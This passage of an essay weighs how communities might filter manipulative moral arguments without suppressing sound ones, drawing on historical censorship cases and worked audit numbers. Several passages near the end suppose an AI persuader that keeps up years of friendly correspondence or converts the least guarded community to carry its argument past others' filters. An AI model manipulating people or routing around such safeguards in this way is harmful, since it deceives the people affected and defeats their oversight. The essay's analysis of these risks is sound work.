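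The Comstock Act shows that a censor with little to gain can still be badly wrong. Congressmen did not get rich by keeping contraceptive advice out of the mail, and many of them probably thought they were doing their duty. Self-interest is a reason to distrust a censor, but ruling it out rules out only one source of error.

The law on communist mail does fairly well in the table, although many readers would have been afraid to return the card. China's firewall has an exit too, though few people use it. Chinese officials sometimes reverse themselves. In 2020, after the doctor Li Wenliang died of a new virus he had warned colleagues about, police in Wuhan withdrew their reprimand of him for the warning. But Li had been right about a fact that nobody could still deny. It is much harder to imagine officials withdrawing a reprimand because they had come to agree with someone about constitutional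 democracy.

John C. Calhoun's plan for the Southern mails should worry people who design filters more than any other entry, because it has features many of them would want. He published his reasons in a Senate report. He left each state to decide what to exclude, to keep the power close to voters. He also saw that a censor's power can pass to the censor's enemies. A white South Carolinian who disliked the state's ban could look it up and, in principle, campaign to repeal it, although he might have been jailed or attacked by a mob for trying.

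The enslaved majority of South Carolina could do none of this. Calhoun wanted the states to preserve "the existing relation between master and slave", but only the master could vote. Publishing the law and choosing it locally gave white people some protection against arbitrary censorship but did nothing for enslaved people, who were the subject of the banned arguments.

So whether the harmed can speak should count for more than the other questions. If they can't, good answers to the others shouldn't reassure us much. Some victims, such as pigs, could never speak for themselves, so every community that keeps animals would automatically fail this test. For such victims, we can ask instead whether someone who wants to speak for them can get a hearing.

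### A filter that is nearly always right

Suppose the farming community checks its filter and finds that almost every blocked letter deserved it. The filter may still not be protecting the community. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

In one year, 1,000 moral arguments arrive. Of these, 980 are manipulative, and 20 are sound but unwelcome. The filter blocks 95 per cent of the manipulative ones. Sound arguments that condemn the farms look a lot like attacks, so it also blocks 60 per cent of those:

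manipulative: 980 × 0.95 = 931 blocked, 49 let through

sound: 20 × 0.60 = 12 blocked, 8 let through

share of blocks that were correct: 931 ÷ 943 ≈ 98.7 per cent

The filter raises the share of sound arguments from one in 50 to 8 in 57, or about one in seven. It also leaves the members with only 57 letters, which they can read carefully, as they could not with 1,000. But it removes 12 of the 20 arguments that might have corrected a moral mistake.

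How much this matters depends on which 12 letters they lost. If all 20 made the same case about pigs, the eight that got through would be enough. But a filter's errors usually follow a pattern. It might block all 12 letters about pigs and let in eight about a less sensitive subject, such as how much the community gives to charity. The members would then hear nothing about the pigs, however many people wrote about them.

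An audit could easily miss the problem. If fair-minded reviewers drew 50 blocked letters at random, they would have a slightly better than even chance of finding no mistakes. Reviewers who shared the community's old morality would do worse, because they would think the 12 sound letters were manipulative too and count all 943 blocks as correct. They would also count the eight sound letters that got through as failures and ask for a stricter filter. If the new filter blocked 95 per cent of the sound letters too, only one would arrive each year, and the reviewers would report that the filter had improved.

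For a better audit, the council could pay outsiders to write 100 pairs of letters, with the letters in each pair alike in length, tone and quality of evidence but reaching opposite conclusions about the farms. If the filter blocked 60 of the letters against pig farming and 5 of the letters for it, the council would know that the filter was responding to conclusions, whichever side was right. The pairs would be hard to write, since there may be no evidence on the farmers' side to match the evidence that pigs feel pain, but even roughly matched pairs would reveal a gap as large as 60 to 5.

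### What the tests might get wrong

We mostly remember censors whose opponents later won. Historians write about Copernicus and Beccaria, not about the worthless pamphlets that bishops burned. Many of the thousand titles that Leo XIII dropped from the Index were probably no great loss. Anyone who used the famous cases to estimate how often censors are mistaken would therefore get a figure that was much too high.

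There is also a bias in the other direction, because a censor who completely destroys a good argument leaves nothing to remember. Mill thought the authorities had put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther, and we know even less about the books that Italian scholars decided not to write. Nobody can say which bias is larger. Court records are a little less selective than memory, but film companies presumably went to court mainly when they expected to win, and the Supreme Court could cite only three cases.

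The seven questions test whether a system could discover its mistakes, however often it makes them. The Index and the Southern mails unsurprisingly do badly in the table, since people who write tests after studying famous failures will naturally write ones that those cases don't pass. The questions would be more trustworthy if someone tried them on a few dozen little-known restrictions, including some that clearly worked.

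Another objection is that in moral philosophy, it may be impossible to judge how something persuades people without also judging its conclusion. A film of a slaughterhouse makes people feel sick. A farmer might call that manipulation, because disgust bypasses judgment, and the film-maker might reply that disgust is the correct response to what happens there. They disagree about the treatment of pigs as much as about the film. If Wei Dai is right that nobody yet knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth, no filter can sort good reasoning from bad by its form.

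This objection succeeds against any filter meant to recognise manipulation in general, but it is much weaker against narrower rules. People don't need a theory of ethics to tell whether a letter's sponsor is hidden, whether a quotation is forged, or whether the same sender has written 400 times this week. A community could enforce those rules strictly and still allow the slaughterhouse film. It would let in some manipulation that a broader filter would catch, which could do serious harm if AI persuaders become strong enough.

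The most troubling objection is that a censor can satisfy every test on paper. Pope Benedict XIV's 1753 rules for the Congregation of the Index, for example, contained careful safeguards. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Index of Prohibited Books*, revisers had to know the book's language and subject, and no single reviser could condemn a Catholic author. If a second reviser disagreed with the first, a third read the book without knowing who the other two were. Benedict also warned the Congregation's advisers not to assume that their job was to get books condemned, and told them to read a respected theologian's ambiguous passages in his favour where they could.

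Thirteen years later the Congregation banned Beccaria. The rules could not have prevented this, because they required revisers to judge books solely by the Church's general teaching and dogmas. Even a perfectly impartial reviser would condemn a sound argument if it contradicted a mistaken teaching, as would the fair-minded but conventional reviewers of the farmers' filter. Outsiders could not easily check the reasoning either, because everyone involved had to keep the proceedings secret. The Congregation's secretary could explain its criticisms only to the author or his representative, and only at the author's request. In *Benedikt XIV. und die Reform des Buchzensurverfahrens*, Wolf and Schmidt (2010) ask whether the reform introduced anything new or only wrote down existing practice.

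The best response is to look at results instead of rules. A sceptic can ask how many people appealed last year, how many won and how long they waited. She can also stop ten members in the street and ask each to state the best case against the farms. A dishonest council could invent the appeal figures, but it would struggle to coach the whole village to explain an argument nobody there had heard.

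### Holding letters for a while

A community that accepted all this might still want some defence against a flood of tailored letters. Instead of deleting them, it could hold each one for a fixed time, such as a week. The delay would give members time to check the facts and find out who paid for the letter. It would also weaken any persuader that relied on catching people when they were tired or upset.

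*Freedman* shows which safeguards keep a delay from becoming a ban. A Baltimore exhibitor was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the censors, though the state admitted it would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Maryland's procedure lacked three safeguards. The censor had to bear the burden of proof, and had to approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The court then had to decide promptly. In an earlier Maryland case, clearing a film had taken six months of appeals. The justices pointed to a New York law on obscene books that required a judge to hold a hearing within a day of the two sides joining issue and to rule within two days of the end of the trial. Three years later, the Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for officials to take before going to court.

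Even a short delay can defeat an argument that depends on timing. A letter about the farms is much less useful if it arrives the week after the community votes on them. The Court also noticed that an exhibitor might give up because no single film justified a long lawsuit, and a stranger with nothing to gain from the pigs' welfare has even less reason to persist. But the delay would do little against an AI system prepared to keep up a friendly correspondence for years.

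### Sealed archives and expiry dates

The council could also lock away the letters it blocks and review them later. German libraries have done something similar for more than four centuries. In 99% Invisible's *The Giftschrank*, the historian Stephen Kellner describes the "poison cabinet" that the Duke of Bavaria's library set up in the 1580s for about 500 works that the Church opposed. Scholars who defended the Church could consult them with the duke's permission. At one time, the cabinet needed two keys to open.

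These cabinets saved books that a more thorough censor would have burned. The Nazis raided the institute of Magnus Hirschfeld, a gay Jewish doctor who campaigned for sexual minorities, and burned many of his books. But the Bavarian library kept some of his work in its cabinet so that the regime would know what its enemies had written. After 1945, *Mein Kampf* went into the cabinet instead. The contents depended on who was in power, and nobody had to remove a book from the cabinet until the government changed. West German libraries thinned out their cabinets, while East German ones filled theirs. Elena Demke, then a student, got into the locked collection in Leipzig with a professor's help, hoping to meet other dissidents, but found people reading Western fashion magazines.

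An archive therefore needs a date by which somebody must either release a work or justify keeping it restricted. Germany's list of media considered harmful to young people works roughly like this. Entries normally lapse after 25 years, according to the federal agency that keeps the list (BzKJ (2008)). A panel can renew an entry only if it re-examines the work and finds it harmful by present standards, and authors can apply for removal sooner. In 2025, the agency's board dealt with 208 cases on its own initiative, a category that includes decisions on renewals (BzKJ (2026)). The government publishes additions and removals in its official gazette, as the State of Bavaria's *VJuSchG* explains, though a lawsuit against a listing does not suspend it.

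Twenty-five years is a long time to leave an injustice in place, and far too long if the community plans to make its conclusions permanent after ten years. The review would have to come before any irreversible decision. Standards may also not have changed by then, in which case the panel will renew the block.

Renewal can also become automatic. In *The History of England from the Accession of James II*, the Victorian historian Macaulay writes that the Commons once resolved to continue press licensing without a vote and apparently without discussion. Members took an interest only after a scandal ruined one of the licensers, Edmund Bohun. According to Cannon's *Licensing Act*, Parliament then renewed the act in 1693 for just two years and let it lapse in 1695. Many other controls on the press remained, but within ten years England had an established newspaper press.

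The end of licensing also shows why an expiry date is useful. Macaulay complained, in a passage that Kazan quotes, that the Commons gave reasons with "not a word" on the great question of whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse. They wrote about monopolies, search warrants and books going mouldy at the customs house. Because the act was due to expire, its opponents only had to convince people that it was a nuisance. If they had needed to persuade the Commons that free printing was right in principle, licensing might have lasted much longer.

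### An advocate for the blocked letter

A letter's author can't attend the meeting where the council decides whether to block it, so the council could appoint someone to argue for letting it in. Benedict XIV's rules included a similar provision, but only for books that the Congregation thought might be acceptable if revised. For these, it was supposed to hear the author if possible, or else appoint one of its own advisers to defend the work. That adviser was a colleague of the censors and had to argue from the doctrines they all shared.

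*The Roman Index of Forbidden Books* gives a reason for not hearing authors at all. A reader can't ask the author what he meant, so the censors should judge the book as the reader will find it. That makes sense for deciding whether a passage is misleading, but much less for deciding whether the author is right, since he may have a good answer to an objection that has only just occurred to the censors.

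Experiments suggest that an appointed advocate is a poor replacement for someone who believes the argument. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which someone played the role. They tested three versions of the role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate privately held the view he was defending. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

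*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports a more encouraging result from groups of three who made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. Having a devil's advocate made a group less likely to keep backing a losing choice, but this finding applied to groups whose members had disagreed at the start. A community that has spent years behind a filter may have no disagreement left for an advocate to work with. It would probably do better to invite the letter's author to the meeting, or someone else who has given up pig farming and can explain why. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, adds that a single challenger can free other people to disagree with a majority even when the challenger is wrong.

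### Several communities with different filters

If every community used a different filter, no single mistake could block an argument everywhere. Divided Europe worked somewhat like this for authors whom Rome had banned. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a whole world organized this way, where people form communities with whatever rules they like and anyone may leave. The communities could also learn from one another. If three communities let in the letters about pigs and two of the three gave up pork within five years, the others would have a reason to ask what the letters said.

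A variety of communities does not help someone stuck in the wrong one. Boston had antislavery newspapers in 1845, but a woman enslaved in Georgia could not read them or move there. Nozick saw a similar difficulty with children. They need to know what other ways of life exist before they can choose to leave, but their parents may think it important that they never find out. Communities might also agree to enforce one another's bans, as Hall feared the American states would.

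The communities could try to prevent this by agreeing that every filter must let in a yearly account of what the other communities now believe and why, and that nobody may stop an adult from leaving. This would keep at least one route open for an unwelcome argument. It would also give an AI persuader an obvious target, the least guarded community. If the persuader converted that community, its sincere yearly account would carry the persuader's argument past everyone else's filters.
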